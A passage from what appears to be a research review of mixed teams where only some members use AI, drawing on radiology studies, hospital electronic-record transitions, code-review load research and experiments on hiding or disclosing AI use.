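A non-user may make the opposite mistake and reject AI output that is right. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, calls this "algorithmic aversion" and treats it as the counterpart of automation bias. On a mixed team, a reviewer might send back good work because they suspect AI wrote it, or ignore a real fault because a colleague's AI tool found it.

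Dratsch's figures show that even people who often follow wrong suggestions commonly reject correct ones. When the suggested category was right, very experienced radiologists still chose a different one in 18% of cases, and inexperienced radiologists did so in 20%. If the very experienced had simply distrusted AI more, they should have rejected more of the correct suggestions too. Instead, they seem to have been better at recognizing wrong suggestions.

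Under-reliance may also explain the result of a trial in Sánchez's review. Fifty doctors worked through difficult cases, and those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, or they may have written poor prompts, but the trial tested neither explanation. GPT-4 is now an old model, and as models improve, a larger share of what sceptics reject will be correct, so rejecting it will do more harm.

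It is much less clear that non-users are especially prone to this. A senior radiologist who advised on *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* thought that bad experiences with older detection software might have made many colleagues distrust AI. The researchers designed their study with this assumption in mind, but it was not a finding. In Yu's study, people with no experience of AI tools gained about as much from assistance as people with some, but everyone received training on the system first. Untrained non-users who have avoided AI on principle might behave differently.

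Excessive suspicion can look like good oversight, because a reviewer who objects to everything never misses an error. Suppose a team produces 100 AI-drafted notes, five of which contain a serious mistake. A sceptic who doesn't use AI queries 40 notes, including four of the five bad ones. A colleague who uses AI queries eight, including three of the bad ones. The sceptic misses fewer of the bad notes (20% against 40%) but raises 36 false alarms, compared with the colleague's five. If the author gets tired of the false alarms and dismisses half of the sceptic's queries unread, only about two of the four bad notes the sceptic found will be corrected. The colleague's queries would then lead to three corrections, provided that the author still reads them.

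## What happened to checking when colleagues used electronic health records differently?

Hospitals had mixed teams long before AI. When a hospital replaces paper charts with an EHR, staff usually go through a period when some work on screen, some on paper and some on both, while all rely on one another's notes. Research on this transition shows how checks can fail when colleagues work differently. The evidence is only indirect for AI, and it comes mostly from interviews, observation and system logs. None of the studies described here compared how many errors staff caught on mixed and uniform wards.

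### How a rollout produces mixed practice

A hospital may introduce electronic records one ward at a time, keep paper for complicated prescriptions such as insulin, or let departments run their own systems. Even when everyone has the same software, some people follow the intended procedure and others work around it.

For *Exploring the implementation of an electronic record into a maternity unit*, Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2017) interviewed 19 staff at a hospital in the north of England during the first year of a phased rollout. Staff said some wards were paperless, some relied on paper and some used both. On the labour ward, midwives and doctors recorded care during labour and wrote the delivery summary on paper. Someone then entered the summary into the new system.

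Scantlebury and colleagues blame many of the unit's problems on the phased approach. But they studied no hospital that had switched all at once, and they say evidence comparing the two approaches is limited. A sudden switch would shorten the overlap, but everyone would be learning the new system at the same time. A 2019 review of 79 papers by Farre, Heath and colleagues, *How do stakeholders experience the adoption of electronic prescribing systems in hospitals?*, found that hospitals valued piloting a system first, despite the risks of running paper and electronic prescribing together. Hospitals typically moved quickly from pilot to full use. That suggests they consider the overlap dangerous, but it doesn't show which approach harms fewer patients.

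### What goes missing between paper and screen

Staff in the maternity unit complained that they had to "do everything twice", and they worried that important information was being lost between the paper and electronic records. Some colleagues still treated paper as the main record and wrote more there. Others did not know that a patient had two sets of notes, did not check both or had no time to fill in both. As a result, the next doctor might never see a midwife's accurate note.

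Paper notes had problems too. Women carried them to appointments and sometimes lost or forgot them. With the electronic record, staff could look up a patient at any hour and no longer had to decipher handwriting. But other hospitals could not open the electronic record, although they could read the paper notes a woman brought with her.

The new system also ended a check that nobody had planned. A consultant explained that a doctor and a midwife used to see patients together, and each would notice things the other missed. This helped most in delicate cases, such as suspected domestic violence. The midwife now had to log in and enter information separately, so the two saw patients in different rooms, and the consultant did not know what had happened in the midwife's room. This is one person's account, but it shows how software can remove a second observer without anyone intending it.

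Australian hospital clinicians made similar complaints in a 2020 survey. Lloyd, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Medical and nursing clinician perspectives*, analysed free-text comments from 85 doctors and 27 nurses. One doctor often had to search a paper record, a scanned record and a department's own electronic record for information. Another said that staff using different screens could not see important information entered elsewhere. A nurse described errors by people who had moved between health districts and assumed that the system worked as it had in their last job. People with complaints were probably more likely to comment, so the survey is better evidence of the kinds of problems that can occur than of their frequency.

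*Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (2005) reports that doctors at an American teaching hospital ignored reminders to renew antibiotics because the reminders were on paper charts and not in the ordering system. This was one of 22 types of error risk that the researchers linked to the system. AHRQ, the US government's health-care research agency, cautioned that the study covered one hospital and one product.

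In *Understanding prescribing errors for system optimisation* (Raban, Merchant and colleagues, 2024), two pharmacists reviewed 1,696 prescribing errors from a children's hospital in Sydney. They judged whether the design of the ordering system had probably contributed to each error, and repeated steps they were unsure about in a test version of the software. They classed 526 errors (31%) as technology-related, meaning they would have been unlikely or impossible on paper. The count leaves out errors that the software prevented, so it does not measure the software's net effect.

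Raban and colleagues had developed an earlier classification from errors at two adult hospitals. In the new version, they added the use of hybrid systems as a contributing factor, with four subtypes:

- errors during the move from paper to electronic prescribing
- errors while the electronic system is down
- errors when staff keep paper charts for some prescriptions
- errors when different electronic systems operate in the same hospital

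Only the first of these ends with the rollout.

One patient had a paper order for a drug, and a placeholder in the electronic system was supposed to alert staff to it. Someone misused the placeholder, and the patient got a duplicate order. In a few other cases, staff used the placeholder correctly, but a duplicate still occurred because the paper chart and the electronic system were both in use. Such hybrid systems usually appeared alongside another cause, which suggests that they mostly make ordinary slips easier to commit or harder to spot.

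### Why people work around the record

The most detailed study of workarounds comes from a large Dutch university hospital that adopted an EHR in 2015. For *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage* (2017), Blijleven, Koelemeijer and colleagues observed and interviewed 31 doctors, 13 nurses and 3 clerks, and recorded about 200 hours of video. Their fieldwork began about six months after the system went live and lasted about 14 months.

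They identified 15 reasons for workarounds. Five concerned the system's users, such as not knowing how to do something or copying a colleague. Four concerned the technology, four the organisation and its rules, and two the task itself, such as having to type while examining a patient. They then judged how the most prominent workarounds affected the safety, effectiveness and efficiency of care. Counting the ratings in their tables gives the following totals for 49 workarounds.

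| Effect of the workaround | Safety | Effectiveness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Worse | 25 | 27 | 30 |
| Little or no change | 20 | 17 | 11 |
| Unclear | 3 | 3 | 1 |

These are judgements about likely effects, not counts of harmed patients, and the researchers chose prominent examples. Still, 30 of the 49 workarounds took extra time rather than saving it. People often used them because the system prevented them from recording what they needed to, or because they did not know how to record it. Of the seven that saved time, five made care less safe.

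Workarounds also spread between colleagues. One doctor learned that a field meant for newborn intensive care could hold free text beside each name in a patient list. Doctors in other departments quickly copied the trick. This annoyed the newborn unit's staff, who felt it polluted their own patients' records. The field's meaning now depended on who had filled it in.

Workarounds caused by lack of knowledge became less common as staff gained experience, but other workarounds became more prominent. Training alone would therefore not have made everyone use the record the same way.

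### One dose, followed through the team

One doctor in the Dutch study wanted a patient to take 3.75 mg of prednisone a day, or one and a half 2.5 mg tablets. The system offered only 2.5 mg or 5 mg, because the hospital had based its list of options on the pharmacy's stock. The doctor ordered 2.5 mg and typed the intended dose into several text fields.

This let the doctor finish the order without waiting for someone to change the list, although Blijleven and colleagues judged that it made care less efficient overall. It also leaves the next doctor with less information. If the patient returns to hospital and that doctor reads only the medication overview, the patient will get a third less medication than intended. The prescriber was "one hundred percent sure" that one of their patients would eventually suffer a medication error this way.

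The other checks would probably still happen, but they would use the wrong number. Software that looks for dangerous doses would find nothing unusual in a 2.5 mg order. A nurse who compared the tablet with the order would find a match, just as the barcode scan matched the mistaken antibiotic order described earlier. Only a colleague who reads the free text can catch the discrepancy, and someone who always uses the dose field as intended has little reason to look there.

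Another workaround removed a check altogether. Hospital policy required clinicians to re-enter a do-not-resuscitate order each time a patient was admitted, even though the order was valid for up to a year, mainly to catch patients who had changed their minds without saying so. Some patients came in every week, and clinicians considered the repetition a waste of time, so they entered the order only once.

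When a doctor saves time by not prescribing electronically, the work sometimes moves to a colleague. *The impact of electronic prescribing systems on healthcare professionals' working practices*, a 2019 review, describes nurses who gave a drug on a doctor's verbal or paper order because the doctor was too busy to prescribe it electronically. The nurse then wrote the order on the medication card by hand or called to remind the doctor. Any warning the software gave when the doctor later entered the order would have come after the patient had received the drug.

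### Workarounds that protected the patient

Blijleven and colleagues rated only one of the 49 workarounds, asking a colleague to check, as making care safer. A doctor who was unsure how to order an allergy test asked a colleague to review the draft later that day. This inconvenienced the patient, who had to go home and phone for an appointment, but the doctor's uncertainty about the software had led to a second check that the official procedure did not require.

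Other workarounds improved care in ways that the software did not support. Some clinicians wrote keywords on paper during a visit so that they could look at the patient, then typed them up afterwards. *Exploring Workarounds Related to Electronic Health Record System Usage*, the protocol for the Dutch study, gives the example of deliberately ordering the wrong drug so that the alert will suggest the right one.

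A hospital that tried to eliminate every workaround would lose the useful ones too. The Dutch hospital tried to keep the workarounds that improved safety and make them part of normal procedure. Farre and colleagues likewise found that some hospitals temporarily made workarounds official when they reduced a known risk in the system.

### Who reads the message?

An EHR can also make people think they have told a colleague something when they have not, because they assume that once information is in the computer, the right person will see it and act on it. Ash, Sittig and colleagues (2007), in *The Extent and Importance of Unintended Consequences*, call this an "illusion of communication". In their survey of 176 US hospitals with electronic ordering, 84% rated changes in communication as moderately to very important. About half of the comments on the subject described a benefit, which was that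 staff now needed to clarify fewer orders.

The importance of these problems was unrelated to how long the hospitals had used electronic ordering, which ranged from six months to 25 years. Most respondents were information technology staff with clinical backgrounds, who may have seen less of these problems than people on the wards did.

Pharmacists at a Birmingham hospital could attach electronic messages to prescriptions, but often nobody recorded having received them. Pontefract, Hodson and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmacist-Physician Communications in a Highly Computerised Hospital*, analysed 34,506 of these messages from 2012. Staff signed off 46.6% of them, which was supposed to show that someone had received the information. But pharmacists did 39.3% of the signing off, sometimes perhaps to clear old messages from the screen, so other staff signed off only about 28% of all messages.

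For 9,991 messages, the researchers could check whether anyone had made the change the pharmacist requested. Someone had in 35.8% of cases, and within 24 hours in about 20%. Requests about high-risk medicines were somewhat less likely to lead to a change. Messages from the most senior pharmacists were less likely to be signed off than those from the most junior, but more likely to be acted on, so a missing sign-off did not mean that nobody had read the message.

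These figures do not mean that doctors ignored two thirds of the pharmacists' requests, because a doctor may have considered a request and rejected it for good reason, and the study did not cover conversations on the ward. But other studies of pharmacists' advice in hospitals with electronic ordering found acceptance rates of 86–90%, so doctors may have missed many of the messages. The messages appeared as a small icon beside the prescription, were not addressed to a named person, and gave the doctor no way to reply. Pontefract and colleagues also suggest that old messages left on the screen made new ones harder to notice.

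### A logged check may not be a real one

Hospitals also use barcodes to check that a nurse is giving the right drug to the right patient. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied five US hospitals and found 15 types of workaround with 31 probable causes, including dead batteries and chewed wristbands. In a month of logs from four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medications.

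Workarounds that leave a normal-looking log are more worrying for oversight. Some nurses scanned copies of patients' barcodes that they had stuck to doorframes or carried on their belts. The log would presumably look the same as if they had scanned the patient's wristband. Hospitals often required a second nurse to confirm high-risk drugs, who sometimes did so without looking. The record then showed two checks when there had been one at most.

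Override logs can therefore greatly understate how often people depart from the procedure. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals* (2020) reports a study in four Dutch hospitals, where researchers watched nurses without revealing what they were studying. According to Patient Safety Solutions, they saw at least one workaround in 62.7% of almost 6,000 drug administrations. This figure is not directly comparable with Koppel's 10.3%, because the hospitals and definitions differed, but observers can count workarounds that no override log would contain. Workarounds have also persisted, and *"I know I shouldn't but …": the inevitable tension of using workarounds* (2025) describes nurses who left the electronic record in the corridor and gave drugs from memory or from a printed list.

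### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI scribe that a hospital buys and connects to its records is fairly similar to an EHR, but a chatbot on someone's own phone is much less similar.

| | Electronic health records | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Usually compulsory once installed | Often optional |
| Visibility | Colleagues share the record, and the system logs who did what | Employers can log the tools they provide, but often not personal accounts |
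| Output | A faulty default affects everyone who uses it | The same request can produce different answers |
| Role | Mostly stores and passes on what people enter | Also drafts, summarises and suggests |

AI use is less visible than the use of a template, which makes mistakes harder to trace. The Sydney pharmacists could see whether a prescriber had used a template or a dose calculator, and then try the same steps themselves. Someone investigating an AI-drafted note might not know that AI was involved, and could get a different draft by repeating the request. Variable output also makes faults harder to learn. Staff at the Dutch hospital knew that some standard sets of orders contained mistakes and corrected them every time. An AI tool may also have typical faults, but colleagues can't warn one another about them by pointing to a particular line in a template.

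Some lessons probably still apply despite these differences because they depend on how people share work rather than on the software. A reviewer needs to know where colleagues put important information. If one doctor's scribe lists a drug reaction under allergies and another doctor types it into the history, the nurse may miss it even though both notes are accurate. People may also assume that a colleague has read something because it is in the system, and this problem could easily get worse if AI makes notes longer. Signing an AI-drafted note, like scanning a barcode, does not prove that someone checked it.

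AI use may also lead to something like the maternity unit's loss of joint appointments. A doctor who would once have asked a colleague to check an order they were unsure about might now ask a chatbot, and the colleague would never learn of the doubt. No study described here tested this, but this change would remove the kind of workaround that made care safer in the Dutch hospital.

Moving everyone onto one system is the obvious remedy for a hybrid record, but it is much less suited to uneven AI adoption. Paper is useful when the computers fail, but keeping half of a patient's notes on it adds no independent judgement about the patient, whereas a colleague who works without AI may add one. The EHR studies support the worry that people who work differently will struggle to check each other's work, but they provide almost no evidence on whether a non-user catches errors that AI users miss.

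Uneven use may also last longer with AI. A hospital can eventually stop accepting paper orders, as the Dutch one did. An employer can require staff to use an AI tool, but getting them all to delegate the same share of their work to it would be much harder, and the tools keep changing.

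## What does one person's heavy AI use do to the people who review the work?

When one person produces more with AI, colleagues have more to review. Suppose six developers each submit five changes a week, and each change gets a 30-minute review, for a total of 15 hours a week. Two of the six then start using AI heavily and triple their output, so 50 changes arrive each week instead of 30. If the team still spends 15 hours on review, each change gets 18 minutes.

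The team could respond in other ways, but each has a cost.

| Response | Result in the example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review faster | 18 minutes per change | Reviewers may miss more |
| Let changes wait | The queue grows by 20 changes a week | After four weeks, nearly three weeks' reviewing is waiting |
| Spend longer on review | 25 hours a week instead of 15 | Ten hours less for other work |
| Submit smaller changes | Each change is quicker to read | Little time saved if the total amount of code stays the same |
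| Automate some reviews | AI alone reviews 20 changes and people review 30 | No colleague checks 40% of the changes |

Much of the extra reviewing can fall on people who have not changed how they work. If the six developers split 25 hours of weekly reviewing equally, each of the four light users reviews for just over four hours instead of two and a half. If everyone instead reviewed as many changes as they submitted, the light users would each still review for two and a half hours, and the two heavy users would each review for seven and a half.

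When one person's heavy AI use gives reviewers more changes to check, more errors will get through even if reviewers stay just as thorough. Suppose one change in ten has a serious fault and reviewers miss 20% of these faults. The team would let through 0.6 serious faults a week if it reviewed 30 changes, and one a week if it reviewed 50. If shorter reviews also raised the miss rate to 30%, it would let through 1.5 a week at the higher volume.

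### Does review become the bottleneck?

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied about 300 million work events, including code changes, completed tasks and calendar entries, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Firms adopted AI at different times, partly because security checks and legal approval take longer at some firms. Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that had adopted AI with changes over the same period at firms that adopted it later or not at all. This isolates the effect of AI if the firms would have changed in similar ways without it.

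Coding assistants, which suggest code to a developer, increased lines of code by 12%, commits (saved sets of changes) by 9% and pull requests by 5%, although only the increase in commits was statistically significant. Agents increased lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. But neither kind of tool significantly increased the number of tasks or projects that firms finished. For agents, the estimates rule out an increase in finished work of more than 12%.

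Chen and Stratton attribute this gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, Woodruff (2026) describes a November revision of Chen and Stratton's paper with data up to August 2026. The revision also supports the view that developers now produce code faster than colleagues can read it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also find that large gains on individual tasks have only partly carried through to released software, which they attribute to human bottlenecks.

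The extra comments and revisions suggest that reviewers at these firms checked AI-written code rather than just approving it. The code may have been worse, the reviewers may have been more careful with it, or both.

This comparison is between firms, so it doesn't show how AI use varied within a team. A 23% rise in pull requests could mean that every developer submits 23% more, or that about one in nine triples their output while the rest submit as many as before. In the second case, a few people create all the extra work, and their colleagues probably review most of it.

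### Where reviewers cut back

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of when each developer at one software company started using AI and how much they used it. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The heaviest quarter of AI users increased their output far more than average and light users did, although productive people may also have chosen to use AI more.

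Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on about 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment.

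These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number without one quadrupled. Reviewers as a group were therefore commenting on a smaller share of pull requests than before.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the reversal rate doesn't include faults that nobody has noticed, and less thorough review would probably let more of those through. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written, so its developers differed mainly in how much they used AI.

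Public software projects seem to have moved in the opposite direction. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to the 14% for human-written pull requests.

However, in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only reviewer was the person who had asked the agent to write the code. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agent-written code gets more or less independent review than human-written code depends on whether that person counts as a reviewer or as the author. Counting them as the author makes more sense for a mixed team, because a heavy user who checks their own agent's work does not provide a second person's judgement.

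### Who does the extra reviewing?

Experienced colleagues may end up doing much of the reviewing. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied Microsoft's open-source projects after the first version of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot appeared in 2021. That version officially supported only some programming languages, so the study compared contributors who worked in those languages with those who worked in others.

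The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits and submitted 17.7% more pull requests. The most active quarter of contributors reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits. The researchers conclude that AI shifted work onto the experts who maintain the projects.

That conclusion is plausible, but a 6.5% rise in reviewing seems too small to fully explain a 19% fall in commits. Xu and colleagues also could not see which individuals used Copilot, and today's tools can produce far more code. Still, the pattern would be familiar to any team where juniors use AI heavily and a few senior people review their work.

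### What reviewers notice

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 others. They asked smaller groups of roughly 240 to 320 people how reviewing had changed since colleagues began writing code with AI. The table shows some of the answers. People who saw no change make up the rest.

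| Change since AI-assisted coding | Agreed, or saw it more often | Disagreed, or saw it less often |
|---|---|---|
| My reviews focus more on higher-level concerns, such as design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| I spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem | 56% | 15% |
| Authors discuss design with me less in advance | 44% | 20% |
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
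| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The author's revisions did not address my comments | 24% | 31% |
| The description lacked the context I needed | 20% | 47% |

One interviewee welcomed the shift towards reviewing design and intent because AI could deal with minor issues and leave people free for "much richer higher-level review", but others had made the shift because they no longer had time to read every line. In the survey, 56% said reviewing drained them more than before, and 24% disagreed.

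Reviewers who look mainly at the design can miss a fault in the details. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke something in the way people normally viewed their mail. The team noticed only after accepting the change.

Interviewees also complained that authors took less care with their submissions. Some authors had not read the code they submitted, and some passed review comments to an agent and sent back whatever it produced. One reviewer tried unsuccessfully to coach an agent through its user, and felt that responsibility had moved from the author to the reviewer.

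The survey supports only part of this complaint. Authors were more often unable to explain their changes than before, but they ignored comments and repeated mistakes less often. Newman and colleagues suggest that the interviewees had a different experience because most were senior developers with heavy review loads. If so, a team's average could hide the problem, since whoever reviews most of a heavy user's work may see far more careless submissions than anyone else.

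### Why polished work is harder to review

Agarwal and colleagues also tried to explain how AI affects reviewers. They collected 38,709 Reddit threads and web articles, used a language model to label the claims in a sample of 3,100, and built a causal theory from those claims, largely by hand. The theory has 26 factors and 67 relationships, most of which run through how closely people read a change and how skilled they are at reviewing.

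According to the theory, a heavier load makes people read less closely because they have less time and lose motivation. People also read polished AI code less closely because it looks finished and competent. Code with no stated reasons is harder to judge, even for a careful reader, who has to work out what it is meant to do. Scepticism about AI, by contrast, makes people read more closely and more slowly, which fits the behaviour of the sceptical developer at TV 2.

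The theory also includes a feedback loop in which reviewers who approve code without understanding it know less about the system, which makes the next change harder to review. In a mixed team, light users could gradually lose the ability to check a heavy user's part of the code even if their general programming skills stay the same.

The researchers have not tested these hypotheses. Public posts overrepresent early adopters and companies with something to sell, and some may be AI-written.

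The idea about polish has some experimental support. Atlassian, which sells teamwork software, asked 903 office workers to review a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two deliberate flaws. It described a self-help website but included no plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site rather than by the fall in requests. Atlassian randomly gave each person a rough version, an AI-polished version or a polished version labelled "Early Draft".

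People who read the polished version without a label were 22% less likely to flag the first flaw, 15% less likely to flag the second, and 18% less willing to give feedback. Yet they spent 62% longer on the review and read 31% more slowly, which implies the polished text was only about 12% longer. As in Cymek's circuit-board experiment, time spent was a poor guide to how well people checked.

Atlassian reports that adding the "Early Draft" label and explicitly asking for feedback nearly removed the effect. Readers were again as willing to criticise the proposal as they were with the rough version, and the share who thought it was nearly final fell from 37% to 21%. But the published results don't give the share who found each flaw with the label, or separate the effect of the label from that of the request. They also leave out the original detection rates, so a 22% drop could mean a fall from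 50% to 39% or from 10% to about 8%.

Polish made little difference to how many flaws managers and people aged 46 or over found, but younger and entry-level workers found far fewer when the proposal was polished. That would make polish less of a problem in teams where senior people review juniors' work. But Atlassian does not say how many people were in each group, and the test used a business proposal from an imaginary colleague. A label might also lose its effect if people attached it to everything they sent, as alerts seem to do when clinicians see too many.

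### Can AI also lighten the load?

AI could reduce the reviewer's work by catching the author's spelling mistakes, missing tests and broken formatting before the review. A colleague could then spend the whole review on whether the change is a good idea. In the six-person example, 18 minutes on design might be more useful than 30 minutes spent mostly on small corrections.

Jellyfish, the engineering analytics company that supplied Chen and Stratton's data, turned on an AI reviewer for its own developers. It reports that their output more than doubled, reviewers requested 39% fewer changes, and bugs per developer fell by 20%. But pull requests took longer from start to finish, which the company attributes to more of them needing human attention at once. The drop in requested changes could also mean that reviewers had become less demanding.

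*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) compares software projects that adopted AI reviewers at different speeds. From the years before language models to the era of agents, review time per thousand lines of code fell by 2.5 days in projects that adopted AI gradually, and by 4.5 days in those that made little use of earlier language-model reviewers and then adopted agents quickly. Projects that rushed to adopt the earlier reviewers saw no significant change in speed and had more "review smells", or signs of poor reviewing practice. Time per line is an imperfect measure, because it can fall when people submit larger changes and reviewers skim them.

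In Newman's survey, about 78% of developers said using AI for review had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. But people who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of work. The most likely explanation is that people with too much to review turn to AI for help. Only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review, so the survey provides almost no evidence about how non-users cope with a heavy user's output.

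AI review also has weaknesses that a busy reviewer might not notice. About 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried just as often that relying on AI had made their own review inadequate.

### Which remedies reviewers prefer

Newman and colleagues asked developers which team practices they had used or seen, and which two had helped most. The last column divides the "helped most" figure by the "used or seen" figure, because people are unlikely to choose a practice they have never encountered.

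| Practice | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own work before submitting it | 41% | 27% | About 66% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% | About 72% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | About 48% |
| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% | About 59% |
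| Authors request review only when a change is ready | 41% | 15% | About 37% |
| The organisation assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% | About 35% |
| The organisation offers review training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% | About 83% |

Self-review before submission ranked first overall. Training was rare, but most people who had encountered it seem to have rated it highly. These are opinions about what helped, and nobody measured whether the practices led reviewers to catch more errors.

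The two most popular practices make the author do more of the work. This seems fair when their AI use creates the extra load, and the author can also best explain what a change is for. It could also slow heavy users down, since they would have to read and understand what their agents wrote before asking anyone else to.

Self-review would solve the problem in the six-person team only if it saved reviewers a lot of time. The four light users still submit 20 changes a week, which take ten hours to review at 30 minutes each. That leaves five hours of review time for the heavy users' 30 changes, or ten minutes each. If colleagues can't check each of those changes properly in ten minutes, the heavy users will have to submit less or do more of the team's reviewing themselves.

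## Who is accountable when colleagues do not know who used AI?

A reviewer who has ten minutes to check a colleague's change has to take much of it on trust. Writing a clinical note or a function by hand takes some thought about the patient or the program, so an author's signature used to be fairly good evidence that someone had understood the work. AI lets people sign work they have barely read, and a colleague who doesn't know AI was used has no reason to trust the signature less.

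### One error, two signatures

Suppose a patient at the clinic described earlier says they take fifteen milligrams of a drug, and the AI scribe writes 50 mg. The first doctor has found the scribe reliable for months and signs the note without checking the dose. A week later the patient asks for more of the drug. The clinic's other doctor, who types their own notes and doesn't know that a scribe wrote this one, trusts the first doctor and prescribes 50 mg without verifying the dose.

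Responsibility for this error can be causal (whose acts led to it), professional (who must answer for it to colleagues, employers and regulators) or legal (who would be liable in court). The table shows roughly how these divide, though the law varies between countries.

| | Causal | Professional | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribe | Wrote the wrong dose | None | None, though its maker might be liable |
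| First doctor | Signed without checking | Answers for the note | Perhaps liable, if a careful doctor would have checked |
| Second doctor | Prescribed from the note | Answers for the prescription | Perhaps liable, if a careful doctor would have queried the dose |
| Clinic | Supplied the scribe without telling all its staff who used it | Answers for training and procedures | Often liable for its employees' negligence |

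The second doctor is in the most awkward position because they must answer for the prescription even though they did not know the dose came from software.

### Why people hide their AI use

Some people hide their AI use because they expect colleagues to disapprove. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) reports interviews with 19 knowledge workers. One, a trainee solicitor, did not tell older colleagues about her faster methods because she thought they looked down on AI. Another, a cybersecurity engineer, kept quiet about using AI because her employer's AI policy was still a draft. She suspected that everyone used AI without admitting it.

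Others don't mention their AI use because silence benefits them or because they see nothing to disclose. One man used AI to fix a colleague's spreadsheet formula and did not correct her when she took him for a genius. A professor compared AI to Google and Excel, which she wouldn't discuss with colleagues either. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), freelancers most often disclosed AI use only when a client asked, either because it seemed irrelevant or because they feared losing trust and future contracts.

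Where colleagues are enthusiastic about AI, people may hide its failures. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) describes a lecturer who would not tell AI-loving colleagues about a failed AI experiment. Reviewers need to hear about such failures so that they know what to look for.

### Is the fear justified?

In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) tested whether people think less of colleagues who use AI. Their four experiments had more than 4,400 participants in all (Dolan, 2025, *People who use AI may pay a social price*).

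In one study, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard at work. Compared with the dashboard group, those who imagined using AI expected others to find them lazier and less competent, and said they would be less likely to disclose the tool. In another study, 1,215 people read about employees who got help from AI, help from another source or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the other two groups.

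In the third experiment, another 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never used it. They knew that their own pay depended on the candidate's performance. Managers who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who did not use it, while managers who used AI frequently were more likely to choose daily users. In the fourth experiment, with 1,006 people, the penalty disappeared when the task was clearly suited to AI.

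The third result matters most for mixed teams. If it holds among colleagues, heavy users have the most reason to hide their AI use from non-users, who are also the people most likely to offer an independent check. But the participants judged strangers from brief descriptions, and Reif thinks the penalty may be weaker between people who already work together.

A similar penalty appears in code review. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed 1,026 engineers the same Python code and varied only how they said another engineer had written it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. People may still mind AI-written code less than AI-written personal messages, according to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial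 intelligence*.

Admitting to AI use also lowers trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that disclosure lowered students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading by 16%, investors' trust in a firm that used it in advertising by 18%, and clients' trust in a graphic designer by 20%. Even frequent AI users trusted people less after a disclosure. Trust fell most when someone else exposed the AI use.

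Some loss of trust could help oversight. If the second doctor had trusted the note less, they might have asked the patient about the dose. But the experiments measured how much people trusted the person who disclosed AI use, not how carefully they then checked the work or how many errors they found. A more worrying result is that trust still fell when people added that a human had reviewed the AI's output. An author who verifies everything and says so may lose about as much trust as one who verifies nothing, and can avoid that loss by not disclosing the AI use.

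Making AI use visible can also change how people use it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026), 450 freelancers categorised images with the help of AI recommendations, and an evaluator's ratings helped decide who would get better-paid work. When the evaluator could see only their accuracy, workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the evaluator could also see how often they switched, the switching rate fell to 26.2%, and the workers' accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

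The workers who knew their AI use was visible followed fewer of the AI's recommendations, which lowered their accuracy because the AI was usually worth following. They did not get better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Their fear of being judged for using AI was reasonable, since workers who later rated one another penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. A team that publishes everyone's AI use could therefore reduce that use without making it more careful.

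### Where should the reviewer look?

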